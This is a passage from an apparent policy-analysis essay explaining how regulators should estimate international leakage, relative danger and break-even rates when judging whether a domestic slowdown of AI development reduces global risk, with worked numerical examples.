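Analysts can easily blame a slowdown for development that rivals had already planned. OMB's 2023 guidance treated the baseline as a forecast of the world without the new rule, which may look very different from the present. An analyst who counts planned foreign development as leakage might estimate a leakage rate of 40 percent when the correct rate is 10 percent. If development abroad is three times as dangerous as development at home, the slowdown keeps 70 percent of its benefit at the correct rate but appears to increase global risk at the mistaken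 one.

The opposite mistake is to count a foreign reaction as part of the baseline. If China started a crash programme because the United States had slowed down, that programme would be an effect of the slowdown. OMB usually attributed the effects of later American regulations to those regulations, which would have their own analyses. But no American agency would analyse a Chinese crash programme separately, so the analysis of the slowdown would have to include it.

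Some analysts might treat zero as the lowest possible leakage rate. If rates of −30, 0 and 30 percent are equally likely, the average is zero, but replacing the negative rate with zero raises the average to 10 percent. If development abroad is twice as dangerous as development at home, that change reduces the slowdown's expected benefit by a fifth.

People who say that someone else will build a dangerous AI if their own country doesn't often assume a leakage rate of 100 percent. That would require foreign developers to replace every cancelled unit of development with work they would not otherwise have done, and to find the chips to do it. If they would have built the AI anyway, their work belongs in the baseline.

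Analysts can also mistakenly count relative danger (*r*) twice. Carbon leakage rates already include the extra pollution from dirtier foreign factories, but the AI leakage rate here measures units of development, so it needs to be multiplied by *r*. A leakage rate measured in units of risk already includes relative danger and should not be multiplied by *r*.

An analysis can also end too early. OMB warned agencies not to choose an end date after which the balance of costs and benefits was likely to reverse. If an analysis of a six-month pause stopped on the day the pause ended, it would miss foreign data centers that kept running for years, any jump in capabilities when American companies resumed training, and later benefits from safety research done during the pause.

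A longer period can change the meaning of *D*. If a company trains a model in July instead of January, the delay removes a training run from the first half of the year but not from the full year. Over the full year, the delay reduces risk only if the company or the rest of society uses the extra time to make the model less dangerous.

### Deciding with uncertain estimates

Nobody knows the leakage rate or the relative danger, but an analyst may not need exact values. It can be enough to know whether leakage is likely to exceed the break-even rate:

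| Relative danger of development abroad | Break-even leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

Suppose an analyst thinks a testing law would cause leakage of between −10 and 15 percent, and that development abroad is between one and five times as dangerous. Even with 15 percent leakage and development abroad five times as dangerous, a quarter of the law's benefit remains, so narrowing the leakage range would not change the conclusion that the law reduces global risk. For a long pause, the analyst might think leakage could be anywhere from −50 to 120 percent, which includes the break-even rate for every relative danger in the table. The analyst should then say that the result could go either way and identify which evidence would most narrow the range.

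Using the average of each range can overstate the remaining benefit if leakage and relative danger rise together. Suppose China is equally likely to barely react, with no leakage and a relative danger of 1, or to start a hurried national programme, with leakage of 40 percent and a relative danger of 3. The averages are 20 percent leakage and a relative danger of 2, which would leave 60 percent of the benefit. But the remaining benefit is 100 percent in the first case and −20 percent in the second, so the true average is 40 percent. Leakage and danger may well rise together, since a government rushing to overtake the leader would probably spend less time on safety.

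Unlikely reactions can also dominate the average. If there is a 90 percent chance of 10 percent leakage and a 10 percent chance of a crash programme that causes 300 percent leakage, the average is 39 percent. With a relative danger of 2, the slowdown keeps 80 percent of its benefit in the most likely case but only 22 percent on average. An analyst who reported only the most likely case would leave out the crash programme, which accounts for most of the average leakage.

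A slowdown also has to save enough lives to justify its cost, which lowers the break-even leakage rate:

*break-even leakage rate = (1 − cost ÷ value of the home benefit) ÷ r*

In the pandemic example, a one-point reduction in risk at home saved an average of 34,000 Americans, or 800,000 people worldwide. Suppose that an agency values each life at $10 million, the slowdown costs $200 billion and development abroad is twice as dangerous. If the agency counts only Americans (domestic standing), the reduction in risk at home is worth $340 billion, and the slowdown is worthwhile if leakage stays below about 21 percent. If it counts everyone (global standing), the reduction is worth $8 trillion, and the limit rises to about 49 percent. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about a slowdown with 30 percent leakage if one counts only Americans and the other counts everyone.

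Clark's objection to uncertain dollar figures also applies to this calculation. A break-even value shows how much a decision depends on the uncertain figures, although it does not remove the uncertainty. An official who doubts the $10 million figure or the chance of a pandemic can change either number and see whether the answer changes.

The same method can compare different ways of slowing down. Suppose that development abroad is twice as dangerous as development at home. A strict cap that cuts 100 units at home with 40 percent leakage reduces global risk by as much as cutting 20 units without leakage. A milder cap that cuts 50 units with 10 percent leakage is worth 40 units. The strict cap would be worth 70 units if chip controls lowered its leakage to 15 percent, and the government would then have to decide whether the additional benefit justified the cost of the controls and the stricter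 cap.
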